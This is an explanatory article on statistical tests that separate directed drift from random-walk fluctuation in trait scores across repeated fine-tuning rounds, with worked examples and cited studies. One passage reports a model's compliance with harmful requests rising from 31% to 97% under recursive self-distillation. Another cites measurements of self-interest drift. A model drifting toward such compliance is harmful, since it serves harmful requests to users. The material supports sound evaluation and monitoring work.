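# Statistical Tests for Telling Directed Drift from Random-Walk Fluctuation across Training Rounds

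## Repeated fine-tuning, trait scores and the two kinds of movement

Fine-tuning is further training of a working language model, usually on a fairly small set of examples. Developers often repeat it, and the examples for one pass increasingly come from the model that the previous pass produced. Between passes they can measure traits such as how readily the model flatters a user, how often it complies with a harmful request, and how gloomy its advice sounds. The scores rarely stay the same. When a score goes from 50 to 53, then 51, then 56, somebody has to decide whether the training pushes the trait the same way every time, or whether each pass moves it at random and the moves have so far happened to add up. Ecologists, economists and palaeontologists have long faced the same question about animal populations, prices and fossils, and many of their tools can be used here too.

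A *round* is one pass of generating or collecting data, fine-tuning on it and measuring the result. A *lineage* is a chain of models in which each round's model supplies the data or the starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for the next. *Replicate lineages* run under the same conditions with independent randomness.

### The loop, restarted and continued

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested a simple version of repeated fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on a small seed set of examples showing a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism. They then trained the next model on the seeded model's answers to a list of open-ended requests for advice, and repeated the cycle, in some runs twenty times. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each model's answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the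 trait, using twelve questions per trait. The average grade is the *trait score*.

Designs differ in where each round begins. In *restarted* training, every round fine-tunes the original model on the newest data, so only the data carry over between rounds. In *continued* training, each round starts from the previous round's weights, so both data and weights carry over. Roe and colleagues restarted when they trained models to imitate example answers, and tried both designs with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a continued design in which a model writes problems, checks the resulting data and trains on them, with a new set of problems each round.

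Restarting limits what a lineage can accumulate, but some change still carries over through the training data. If the round 4 model happens to come out slightly more superstitious than its predecessor, its answers will be too, and the round 5 model learns from those answers. *Break Step* (2026) found slow change of this sort in restarted chains. For one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, a continued chain matched the restarted one after three generations in text diversity and in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This result covers only one model, and neither measure is a behavioural trait. The choice between continuing and restarting seems to matter more for traits, since Roe and colleagues saw reliable growth under continued preference training and hardly any after restarts. If a chain restarted every time and also took its data from outside, nothing would carry over between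 rounds. Its scores would scatter around one level, and it would not count as a lineage.

### The basic model

Two equations describe the movement of a trait:

x(t) = x(t−1) + μ + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + e(t)

Here t counts rounds, and round 0 is the model before the loop begins. The true trait value x(t) is the average score the model of round t would get over an unlimited number of sampled and graded answers. The *step*, which is the change in x from one round to the next, is the sum of a mean step μ, the same every round, and a random part w(t). The random part has mean zero and variance σ², the *step variance*, and does not depend on earlier steps or on the current trait value. The evaluator observes the trait score y(t), which differs from x(t) by a measurement error e(t) with mean zero and variance v, the *measurement variance*. Most treatments take w and e to be normally distributed. The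 usual reason, given by Holmes (2023) in *Intro to Univariate State-Space Models*, a lecture for ecologists, is that the average of many small disturbances is roughly normal whatever the distribution of each one.

Random steps and measurement errors both make the score fluctuate, but a random step stays in the trait x and carries into every later round, while a measurement error affects only one scoring. After n rounds, the random steps have contributed a variance of nσ² to the net change in score. Measurement contributes 2v, from one error at each end, however long the lineage runs. Holmes likewise notes that the two variances look inseparable but can be estimated separately because their patterns over time differ. Fitting a straight line through the scores attributes all the scatter to measurement error, and fitting a bare random walk attributes all of it to the random steps.

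The model is borrowed from other fields. *Random walk with drift*, a page of teaching material on time-series software, gives the same two equations with u in place of μ. In palaeontology, *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (2016) applies them to fossil lineages, where the mean step determines how directional a sequence is and the step variance determines how volatile it is. Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, call a random walk unbiased if its steps average zero and biased otherwise.

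The word "drift" has two opposite meanings. In "random walk with drift" it means the directed part, μ, but geneticists use it for the random part. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) follows the geneticists. In its model of recursively generated text, "drift", as opposed to selection, is the chance variation that accumulates around a rare word's expected frequency, which stays the same from one generation to the next. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "negative drift" for a sustained decline in the variety of a model's output. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for an unchanged model answering the same prompt differently on different occasions, which is measurement variance and involves no training. Using *directed drift* for a nonzero mean step and *random walk* for a mean step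 of zero avoids the confusion.

### Ten rounds in numbers

In this example, an evaluator scores a trait on a scale of 0 to 100 over ten rounds, which gives eleven scores counting round 0. The steps have a standard deviation of 2, so σ² = 4. The measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, so v = 2.25. The mean step is either 0 or 1, and the evaluator does not know which.

A mean drift of 1 point per round is too small to detect reliably by comparing neighbouring rounds, because the change in score between them has a standard deviation of √(4 + 2 × 2.25), or about 2.9 points. Comparing scores ten rounds apart works better. Over that span, directed drift adds up to 10 points, while the true value in an undirected walk has an expected change of zero, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 4), or about 6.3 points. Measurement noise at both ends raises the standard deviation of the change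 in score to √(40 + 4.5), or about 6.7 points.

So a net move of 10 points is only 1.5 standard deviations of an undirected walk, and about 13% of undirected lineages will move at least that far in either direction by chance. Noise can also hide real drift. A lineage with a true mean step of 1 will score lower at round 10 than at round 0 about 7% of the time.

A random walk can look more directed than people tend to expect. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, shows two simulated sequences from the same process, with a mean step of 0.1 and a step variance of 10. The two sequences look directional, but in opposite directions.

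### Five patterns and what each predicts

A series can follow patterns other than a directed or undirected walk. *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, a study of the size of the units in a colonial animal, fitted five standard models to its fossil series, including both kinds of walk, a pull towards an optimum, and no change at all. Five patterns cover most of the trait-score series an evaluator is likely to see.

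In *no change plus measurement noise*, x is constant and only e varies. In a *random walk*, μ is zero and the random steps accumulate. In *directed drift*, μ is not zero, and random steps usually accumulate on top of it. *Mean reversion* adds a pull towards a fixed level θ: x(t) = θ + b(x(t−1) − θ) + w(t), with b between 0 and 1, so only the fraction b of the previous distance from θ carries over to the next round. When b = 1, there is no pull and the process is a random walk. A *sudden shift* is a change in the rules at one round, after which the trait sits at a new level or moves in a new way. Hunt (2016), in *Gradual or pulsed evolution*, similarly describes punctuated change in fossils as a shift over time in the rules that govern a sequence.

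The patterns can match in past rounds and still differ in future ones. Suppose the true value at round 10 is 60. For mean reversion, let the fixed level be 50 and b be 0.7. For the sudden shift, suppose the jump has already happened and nothing else is moving.

| Pattern | Expected true value at round 20 | Standard deviation around it |
|---|---|---|
| No change plus measurement noise | 60 | 0 |
| Random walk | 60 | 6.3 |
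| Directed drift, mean step 1 | 70 | 6.3 |
| Mean reversion towards 50 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Sudden shift, already past | 60 | 0 |

The predictions hold only in the middle of the scale. Scores cannot exceed 100, so steps must shrink near the ends, and a long directed run will level off regardless of its cause.

For safety, predicting where a trait score will go matters more than naming the type of movement. Suppose a developer will tolerate a score of at most 80 for an unwanted trait. Directed drift of 1 point per round takes a model from 60 to that limit in about twenty rounds, and the only lasting fix is to find and remove the cause of the drift. Mean reversion towards an acceptable level may need no action. A sudden shift calls for checking the data and settings of the round in which it occurred. If the movement is all measurement noise, changing the training in response is wasted effort, and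 the money is better spent on scoring more answers.

A random walk can also be unsafe. In the example, its standard deviation reaches 20 points after a hundred rounds, so some lineages will end up far from their starting score without any directed drift. A developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and rerun the rounds, which draws new random steps and will probably give a less extreme result. If the cause is directed drift, rerunning only delays the problem, because the scores will move in the same direction again.

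Strong directed movement does occur. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to give, without a cue, the answers they would have given with a harmless cue such as the word "Excellent". In one setting, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3 14B complied with rose from 31% to 97%, averaged over three runs. They report the training epoch with the highest combined score on two benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the final figure, but a 66-point rise is very hard to attribute to chance. A change that large doesn't require a sensitive test. The tests are more useful for changes of 5 or 10 points, which also leave time to act.

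### Testing, and the noise of an unchanged model

A *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a test can reject, here usually that the mean step is zero. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true, and most researchers set it at 5% by convention. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, such as a mean step of 1.

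In the running example, a test that uses only the net change needs a threshold of 13.1 points in either direction to keep its false-alarm rate at 5%. Even with the variances known exactly, its power against a mean step of 1 is then about 32%, so it would miss about two in three directed lineages.

A study can reject the null hypothesis that the model has not changed without rejecting the null hypothesis that its changes have no direction. If the true value had not moved, the net change in score would exceed 4.2 points only 5% of the time. An undirected walk exceeds 4.2 points after ten rounds in just over half of all lineages. A significant difference between the first model and the last therefore shows that the true value moved, but gives very little evidence about whether it will keep moving.

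Still, the evaluator has to know v first, and can find it by scoring the same model twice. The true difference between the two scores is zero, so any observed difference is measurement error, and its variance is 2v. In the running example, two scorings of one model would typically differ by about 2.1 points.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and runs one. (Kaplan uses "drift" for any change in a model's tendencies, directed or not.) One question set measures self-interest, meaning whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources or access. It has 30 questions in six paraphrases each, and every model configuration answered all 180 items twice. The gap between the first sample and the second averaged 0.6 percentage points over 40 configurations, while a typical single gap was about 3 points. The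 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40, as expected from a 5% false-alarm rate. If the 3 points is a standard deviation, each sample has roughly 2 points of measurement error, close to the 1.5 in the running example.

Kaplan computed the intervals by resampling. He drew questions at random from the 30, with replacement, and recomputed the difference, repeating this 10,000 times to see how much the difference varied. He kept each question's paraphrases together because a model that answers one paraphrase badly tends to answer the others badly too. In his data, that correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. An evaluator who treated the 180 answers as independent would get an interval that is too narrow, and would conclude far too often that an unchanged model had moved.

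Kaplan also quantifies how large a change a finding of "no change" cannot rule out. The smallest change a comparison can detect with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points in the most favourable case and 6.5 to 11 points in others. When a comparison detects nothing, he reports the smallest range around zero that contains its 90% interval. One model, fine-tuned on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, stayed within 3 points of a version trained on only correct advice. That bound applies only to the test's settings, which let the model reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same two models differed by 30 points.

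A null test run in one session can still understate v for a lineage that an evaluator scores over weeks. Kaplan's readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the typical gap between two samples. He reran the unmodified model in every session as a control. An evaluator can do the same for a lineage by rescoring the round 0 model alongside each new one. Because the round 0 model is fixed, a change in the judge or the server will show up in its scores.

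## Where random steps come from and what gives them a direction

Repeated training on finite samples produces a random walk even when nothing in the procedure favours a direction, so a random walk is a natural null hypothesis. A finite sample of a model's output always differs a little from the model's underlying distribution. Training the next model on that sample carries the error forward, and sampling from the new model adds another.

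### Refitting a mean

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) study model collapse, the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model output, in a very simple case. Their model is a normal distribution with variance 1, and only its mean has to be learned. The first round estimates the mean by averaging n samples from the true distribution. Each later round averages n samples from the previous round's fitted distribution. T is the number of rounds.

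The average of n such samples differs from its target by a random error with mean zero and variance 1/n. The fitted mean therefore follows the basic model exactly, with μ = 0 and σ² = 1/n, and its variance after T rounds is T/n. With 100 samples per round, the fitted mean is typically 0.1 away from the true mean after one round, 0.32 after ten and 1 after a hundred.

Larger samples shrink the steps. If the sample size doubles every round, the total variance never exceeds 2/n. If it grows in proportion to the round number, the variance still rises without limit, though slowly, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. Sample sizes have to grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded, and Xu and colleagues prove that growth just above linear is enough for a broad class of unbiased estimators. They also ran 25 rounds on US census housing data. Quality kept falling with a fixed sample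 size but levelled off when the size grew as the round number to the power 1.1.

Random steps can also bring a model closer to the truth. Their formula gives the one-dimensional estimate after ten rounds a 19% chance of being better than the estimate from real data, so a single lineage that improves is weak evidence that the loop improves models.

### Refitting word frequencies

For text, the simplest model stores only how often each word occurs. In the version Riis analyses, each round replaces a fraction α of a body of text with M new words drawn from the current frequencies. If a word has frequency p, the random step in its frequency each round has variance α²p(1−p)/M. When α = 1, this is the Wright–Fisher process, which population geneticists use to model how gene variants spread or disappear by chance in a finite population.

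These steps average zero, as in the Gaussian case, but their size depends on the word's current frequency, p. They are largest when p is one half and vanish at 0 and 1. If each round replaces all the text, a frequency that reaches 0 or 1 stays there, so a word missing from one round's text never returns. The chance that a word goes missing in a given round is (1−p)^M, where M is the number of new words. With 1,000 new words, this chance is 37% for a word with a frequency of one in a thousand and about 1 in 23,000 for a word with a frequency of one in a hundred.

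In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) study the probabilities of the next word in a fixed context, refitted on n samples each round. Every lineage eventually produces only one word. A word that starts at 10% takes over in 10% of lineages and disappears from the rest, so its average share never changes. The expected number of rounds until only one word remains is between order n and order n², and it was nearer n in their simulations.

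A trait score that is a rate, such as the share of answers that flatter the user, can behave like a word frequency, with steps that shrink as the rate approaches 0 or 1. Tests for rates near these limits then have to allow for the smaller steps.

### Bias, selection and priors

A biased estimator adds an error in the same direction every round. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the learner averages its n samples and then adds 1/√n, which is one standard deviation of the random step. Over T rounds, the total bias grows in proportion to T, while the typical random movement grows in proportion to √T, so after a hundred rounds the directed movement is ten times the typical random movement.

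The size of the error in one round would not reveal whether the steps have a consistent direction. Xu and colleagues compared two learners that each received 200 samples per round. One took an unbiased average of only 100 samples, while the other averaged all 200 and added 1/√200 to the result. Both have a mean squared error of 1/100 per dimension in a single round. After a hundred rounds, the formulas give an error per dimension of 1 for the unbiased learner and 50.5 for the biased one.

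Increasing the data each round can control a bias that shrinks as 1/√n, provided sample sizes grow faster than t², but it can't control a bias that is the same at every sample size. A useful experiment is therefore to run the loop with several amounts of data per round. Random steps from sampling should shrink as the data grow, while a fixed bias in the training procedure should remain.

Selection is another source of direction. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait, and a quality filter keeps 90% of the answers with the trait and 80% of those without it. The trait's share of the training data is then 52.9%. If each model reproduces its data faithfully and the filter stays the same, the share reaches about 76% after ten rounds. With 1,000 answers per round, sampling alone would move it by only about 5 points over those ten rounds.

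A filter can change a trait it does not target. Riis trained a model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction to predict each word from the previous two, then filtered its output for text that the model could continue without reaching unfamiliar word combinations. The filtered text became more repetitive. Movement under selection can also end. In Riis's 40-round runs of a smaller artificial system, the text settled into a stable state both with a filter that rewarded quality and without one, but only the filter preserved structure that extended beyond the model's own memory.

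The third source is the learner's own expectations. In *iterated learning*, which linguists use to study how languages change, each learner learns from the output of the one before. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses learners that start with a prior, a probability for each possible language before hearing any data. Each learner updates these probabilities using what it hears, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. Over many rounds, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, however much data each learner receives.

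Their two-language case shows how a lineage approaches the prior. Suppose learners who hear language A end up with B 10% of the time, and learners who hear B end up with A 30% of the time. In the long run, the lineage speaks A with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If it starts at B, the probability of A is 30% after one round, 48% after two and 59% after three. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to 75% by 0.6, so 0.6 corresponds to b in the mean-reversion equation.

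### When a prior keeps movement bounded

A prior does the same to the Gaussian mean. Suppose the learner has a normal prior centred on m with standard deviation 0.3 and draws its new mean at random from its posterior. With 100 samples per round, b is 0.9, and a lineage that starts 1 unit from m is on average 0.35 away after ten rounds. With 1,000 samples, b is 0.99 and the average distance after ten rounds is still 0.90. More data slows the approach, but in both cases the lineage ends up scattered around m with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same as the prior's.

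Griffiths and Kalish show that for learners that always choose the most probable value, the outcome depends on the amount of data as well as the prior. In the Gaussian case, these learners settle in a narrower band, with a standard deviation of 0.17 for 10 samples per round and 0.21 for 100. As the prior gets wider, b approaches 1 and the pull disappears. Xu and colleagues' averaging learner has no prior, so its mean wanders without limit.

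Griffiths and Kalish show that, with a finite set of languages, a lineage settles into one *stationary distribution* under two conditions. This distribution is a spread of values that stays the same from round to round and does not depend on the starting point. Every language must be able to lead to every other eventually, and the lineage must not be locked into a fixed cycle. If two or more languages are sinks, which no later learner leaves, the lineage gets stuck in one of them, and its starting point affects which one. Word frequencies under full replacement fail the first condition because a lost word cannot return.

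It is less certain how far this carries over to language models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran such chains on GPT-4 with fixed weights. In one task, GPT-4 predicted a man's lifespan from his current age. A computer then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and GPT-4 predicted again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds per task and estimated that the answers settled after 1 to 11 rounds. In a task about the bias of a coin, most chains ended near 0 or 1. A stationary distribution can therefore have two peaks, with chains moving in opposite directions while the average changes little.

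Zhu and Griffiths did no training, and they warn that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, so retraining the weights can make the chain degenerate. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) credits Ren and colleagues (2024) with showing that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in language models, but Ren and colleagues, like Zhu and Griffiths, passed information through prompts. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the idea to fine-tuning, treating the model's built-in preferences as the prior. In that paper's account, passing on 50,000 passages per generation slows the amplification of biases without stopping it. A b close to 1 would have the same effect.

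A slow approach to a fixed level is hard for an evaluator to distinguish from directed drift. A trait that starts 20 points below its level, with b = 0.95, gains an average of 1 point in the first round and 8 points over ten rounds. Under directed drift with a mean step of 1, it would gain an average of 10 points over ten rounds. The net change in score has a standard deviation of over 6 points, so the 2-point difference is far too small to detect.

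### When the answer depends on the scale

In a variant of the Gaussian example, the learner knows the mean and estimates only the variance. In each round, it draws n samples from the previous fitted distribution and uses their average squared distance from the mean as the new variance. This estimator is unbiased, so the expected fitted variance stays at its starting value in every round. Yet Xu and colleagues prove that the fitted variance collapses towards zero in almost every lineage.

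In a simulation of 10,000 lineages with n = 100 and a starting variance of 1, about 10% had a fitted variance below 0.05 after 100 rounds. After 500 rounds, more than 70% did, and the largest fitted variance exceeded 10,000. A few enormous values keep the expected variance at 1 even though the variance of a typical lineage shrinks.

The fitted variance typically shrinks because its errors multiply. Each round multiplies it by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. In a cruder process that multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, the average factor is also 1, but one rise and one fall together leave 0.75 of the starting value. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. The log of the fitted variance then changes by about −1/n per round on average, with a step variance of about 2/n. The median fitted variance after T rounds is therefore about e^(−T/n)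 of its starting value. For n = 100, that is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500.

So the same lineages have a mean step that is zero on the original scale and negative on the log scale. Whether to call this directed drift depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. The original scale is right for predicting the average over many lineages, while the log scale is more informative about a single lineage. Xu and colleagues argue that the single lineage is what matters, because developers look at the result of one run. The log scale also fits the basic model better, because here only the log steps are independent of the current value.

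Even on the log scale, the direction takes many rounds to show. Over ten rounds with n = 100, the fall has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The mean fall reaches two standard deviations only after about 800 rounds.

A curved change of scale can give a quantity a nonzero mean step even when it had none on the original scale. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of answers and each round refits that share on 100 answers. The share has a mean step of zero, but its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the share with the trait to the share without it, have a mean step of about −0.044. At 90% the mean step in log-odds is about +0.044, and at 50% it is zero. Diversity is also a curved function of word frequencies. In Seddik and colleagues' model, the chance that two randomly drawn words differ falls by a fraction 1/n per round on average, where n is the number of words sampled each round,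 although each word's frequency has a mean step of zero.

An evaluator should therefore choose the scale before seeing the scores and, if a result holds on only one scale, say so in the report. The choice makes little difference for scores near the middle of a 0 to 100 range.

### Noise that repeats every round

The basic model also assumes that each round's random step is new. *Break Step* shows what can happen when that assumption fails. The experiments used eight base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters: two each from the StableLM, Qwen and SmolLM families, and one each from Minitron and Granite. In each round, a model continued 4,200 short openings taken from Wikipedia articles. A filter kept 2,100 continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. The main measure was the fraction of distinct four-word sequences in 800 continuations, which starts near 1 for varied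 text.

The runs differed in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a computer's random draws. vLLM, the software that generated the text, picks each word (strictly, each token) by drawing a random number for every word in the vocabulary, dividing the word's probability by that number, and choosing the word with the highest result. If a whole batch of requests uses one seed, every request gets the same draws at the same position. A word that gets a very small number at position 14 then appears there in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the word more probable. If the next round reuses the seed, the word gets the same small number again, and its higher probability increases its lead over the other words.

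After three rounds with a replayed shared seed, seven of the eight models had a distinct fraction between 0.045 and 0.38. With an independent seed for every request, all seven stayed at 0.98 or above. SmolLM2-1.7B barely reacted to the replayed seed and ended at 0.97. For the two StableLM models, the researchers also separated sharing a seed within a round from repeating it across rounds:

| Seed rule | Same draws for every text in a round? | Same draws in every round? | StableLM-2-1.6B after 3 rounds | StableLM-3B after 3 rounds |
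|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed shared seed | Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| New shared seed each round | Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Fixed seed per request | No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Independent seeds | No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The fast collapse needed both. In the replayed StableLM-2-1.6B chain, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts before any training, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. The push toward the phrase came from one set of random draws, though anyone plotting the counts would conclude that training was pushing the model somewhere. In a sense it was, because the phrase had entered the weights. When sampled with independent seeds, the final model still opened 46% of its texts with it.

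In the basic model, a random step that repeats every round acts like a mean step. If w has the same value in every round, its total over ten rounds is 10w, which has a variance of 100σ², compared with 10σ² for independent steps. In the running example, the standard deviation of the true change over ten rounds would be 20 points instead of 6.3. A test that assumes independent steps would indicate directed drift in most such lineages.

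Replicate lineages do not help distinguish drift from random fluctuation if they all use the same seed, because they share the same random draws. When the researchers reran three replayed chains, the final distinct fractions differed by at most 0.017, which looks like excellent replication. A shared seed can make even different models agree. StableLM-2-1.6B and SmolLM3-3B number most of their words the same way, so they received the same random draws and both came to repeat "La County Public".

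Using a new shared seed each round removes the repetition but leaves large random steps, because one draw affects the whole batch. Some phrases still became more common. "British Army Chief General" first appeared in the StableLM-3B chain in round 4, in 3.4% of texts, and reached 14.5% by round 8. *Break Step* points out that the largest of many undirected walks tends to rise. An evaluator who tracks hundreds of traits and then tests the one that moved most will have the same problem.

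Some movement remained with independent seeds. In five of the eight models, perplexity under GPT-2 large rose over three rounds, and the texts grew longer. The smallest rise in perplexity was a third, and the largest was roughly a doubling. The increase in all five looks directed, but perplexity can rise when a model moves away from ordinary text in any direction, so it does not show that the models moved in a common direction. In the two StableLM models, which the researchers followed for five rounds, perplexity had stopped rising by the end.

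The other three models, Granite and the two Qwens, became incoherent within three rounds. By then, 93% of Granite's texts contained long runs of symbols, yet its distinct fraction stayed near 1 because the incoherent texts differed from one another.

Most of these conditions had only one chain, and all used small models, Wikipedia openings and one training recipe. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words, the two StableLM models lost diversity equally slowly with replayed and independent seeds for six rounds. No chain was tested for a behavioural trait such as sycophancy, so the size of the effect on trait scores is unknown. Still, making each request's seed depend on the lineage, the round and the request is an easy precaution. A lineage that has already run with a replayed seed needs a rerun with fresh draws before anyone attributes its apparent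 direction to the training data.

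## Testing one sequence of rounds for a trend

Repeated training is expensive, so an evaluator often has only one lineage to test. In the running example, that lineage has eleven scores, one for each round from 0 to 10. The most common trend tests fit a straight line to the scores or count how often later scores exceed earlier ones. The null hypothesis in both is that scores scatter independently around a fixed level. A random walk also violates that null, even though it has no direction, so a test for directed drift needs a random walk as its null.

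### The regression slope and the Mann–Kendall count

Least-squares regression finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the scores. Its slope is

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y(t) − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the round numbers and the scores. For rounds 0 to 10 the denominator is 110. The usual standard error is s/√110, where s² is the sum of squared residuals (the distances from the line) divided by 9, the number of scores less the two quantities fitted. At the 5% level, the evaluator reports a trend if the slope is more than 2.26 standard errors from zero.

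The Mann–Kendall test uses only the order of the scores. Its statistic, S, is the number of pairs of rounds in which the later score is higher minus the number in which it is lower. For example, the five scores 50, 53, 51, 56 and 55 form ten pairs. The 50 is below all four later scores, which adds 4. The 53 is above 51 but below 56 and 55, which adds 1. The 51 is below both later scores, which adds 2. The 56 is above the 55, which subtracts 1, so S = 6.

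If the order of N different scores is random, S has mean zero and variance N(N−1)(2N+5)/18. Five scores can come in 120 orders, and 28 of them give an S of at least 6 in either direction, so the p-value here is 23%. With eight or more scores, the normal distribution is a good enough approximation, according to *Analysis of the evolution of agroclimatic risks* (2021), which applies the test to climate records from Mali. To use it, the evaluator moves S one unit towards zero and divides the result by the standard deviation of S. With eleven scores, the variance is 165, and S must be at least 27 to be significant at the 5% level, which means at least 41 of the 55 pairs must be rising.

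The Mann–Kendall test doesn't require a straight line or normal errors. It gives the same result for a rate and for the log-odds of that rate, because changing the scale doesn't change the order of the scores. But the random-order calculation holds only if the scores are independent draws from one distribution, as they are for a model that never changes or a chain that restarts every round with outside data. Romano and Tirlea (2024) prove in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* that when a series has no trend but doesn't meet this condition, the test can have the wrong false-alarm rate however long the series is.

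### False trends in random walks

When the mean step in the running example is zero, the fitted slope averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.68 points per round. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.23, about a third of the true value, so the test falsely detects a trend in nearly half of undirected lineages.

More rounds make this worse. After a hundred rounds, the slope has a standard deviation of 0.22, but the usual standard error is only 0.019, and the test finds a trend in almost nine out of ten undirected lineages. A straight line fits much of a walk's random movement, so the residuals look small. Nelson and Kang (1984), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a line explains about 44% of the variance of an undirected walk at any length, and that the variance of the residuals is only about 14% of the series' true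 stochastic variance.

Regressing individual answers on round number is even riskier. Suppose each trait score averages 180 independent answers with a standard deviation of 20, which gives the measurement standard deviation of 1.5. The regression then has 1,980 data points and a stated standard error of 0.14, although the lineage has taken only ten random steps. This regression would find a trend in about two out of three undirected lineages.

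The best-known demonstration regresses one random walk on another instead of on time. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent 50-point random walks and found a significant relationship in 76 of them at a nominal 5% level. In a similar run, the absolute value of the test statistic averaged 4.5, compared with about 0.8 for ordinary unrelated series. They estimated that the threshold for significance should be 11.2 instead of the usual 2. Adding independent noise to each walk, as measurement error does to a trait score, only reduced the rejection rate to 64%. Phillips later proved, in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, that the statistic has no stable distribution in such regressions and grows without limit as the series get longer.

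A single random step can cause a false positive in the Mann–Kendall test. Suppose a lineage makes one large upward step between rounds 4 and 5 and otherwise shows only measurement noise. Thirty of the 55 pairs span the step, and all thirty rise. The other 25 pairs roughly cancel, so S averages 30 and usually passes the threshold of 27. But in a random walk, that step was as likely to go down as up, and its direction doesn't help predict the next step.

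Mean reversion also produces false trends. Romano and Tirlea give a formula for the variance of the Mann–Kendall statistic in a long series whose neighbouring values are correlated. For a trait with b = 0.7 and no measurement noise, the formula gives 5.5 times the variance that the standard test assumes. A nominal 5% test would then report a trend about 40% of the time, even though the trait always returns to the same level.

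A false trend is most harmful when someone extrapolates it. Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, fitted one line to US output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, and extended both into the 1980s. The two forecasts were far apart, and neither was close to actual output. Their uncertainty bands were too narrow because they allowed only for scatter around a fixed line.

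### What corrections for autocorrelation can do

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. When it is positive, S varies more than it would for independent scores. *Applying different methods to model dry and wet spells at daily scale* (2024) credits Hamed and Rao (1998) with a way to approximate this larger variance. *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* (2020) recommends the modified test for short series. The test's null hypothesis is that the series has no trend, though it may be autocorrelated.

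Romano and Tirlea divide the statistic by an estimate of its true standard deviation. They prove that for a stationary series, one whose probability distribution stays the same over time, the false-alarm rate approaches its nominal value as the series gets longer. A random walk is not stationary, because its variance grows every round. Their null hypothesis is that the series is stationary, so rejecting it for an undirected walk does not count as an error.

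For regression, the usual remedy is a Newey–West standard error, which accounts for the estimated correlations between nearby residuals. Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, tested it on unrelated series of 100 points with an autocorrelation of 0.9, using regressions that already included time. At a nominal 5% level, the uncorrected test gave false positives more than 40% of the time, and the Newey–West version more than 30%. Feasible generalised least squares, which estimates the autocorrelation and transforms the data to remove it, reduced the rate to just under 7%. That is close to the nominal level, but a series with an autocorrelation of 0.9 still reverts to its mean, unlike a random walk, and most lineages have far fewer than 100 points.

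Another remedy is pre-whitening, which means subtracting from each score the estimated share carried over from the previous score and then testing what is left. A real trend also makes neighbouring scores similar, so pre-whitening can remove part of the trend or exaggerate it, as *Prevailing climatic trends and runoff response from Hindukush-Karakoram-Himalaya, upper Indus basin* (2015) warns.

All these methods estimate the autocorrelation from the same short series, usually after removing a level or a fitted line. For a true random walk, that estimate is too low. Nelson and Kang (1981) showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* that the residuals from a line fitted to a random walk appear to cycle with a period of 0.83 of the series length. With eleven scores, fitting the line alone would create an apparent cycle of about nine rounds. Their later paper found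 that the Cochrane–Orcutt method, an early form of feasible generalised least squares, removed only part of the bias towards finding trends.

Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, explain that Cochrane–Orcutt does badly when nearly all of one value carries over to the next, because it can then hardly estimate the level of the line, which makes its slope estimate less accurate. In their large-sample calculation for a random walk, the error in its slope estimate exceeded two standard deviations of the best possible estimate about 20% of the time, compared with about 5% for two better versions.

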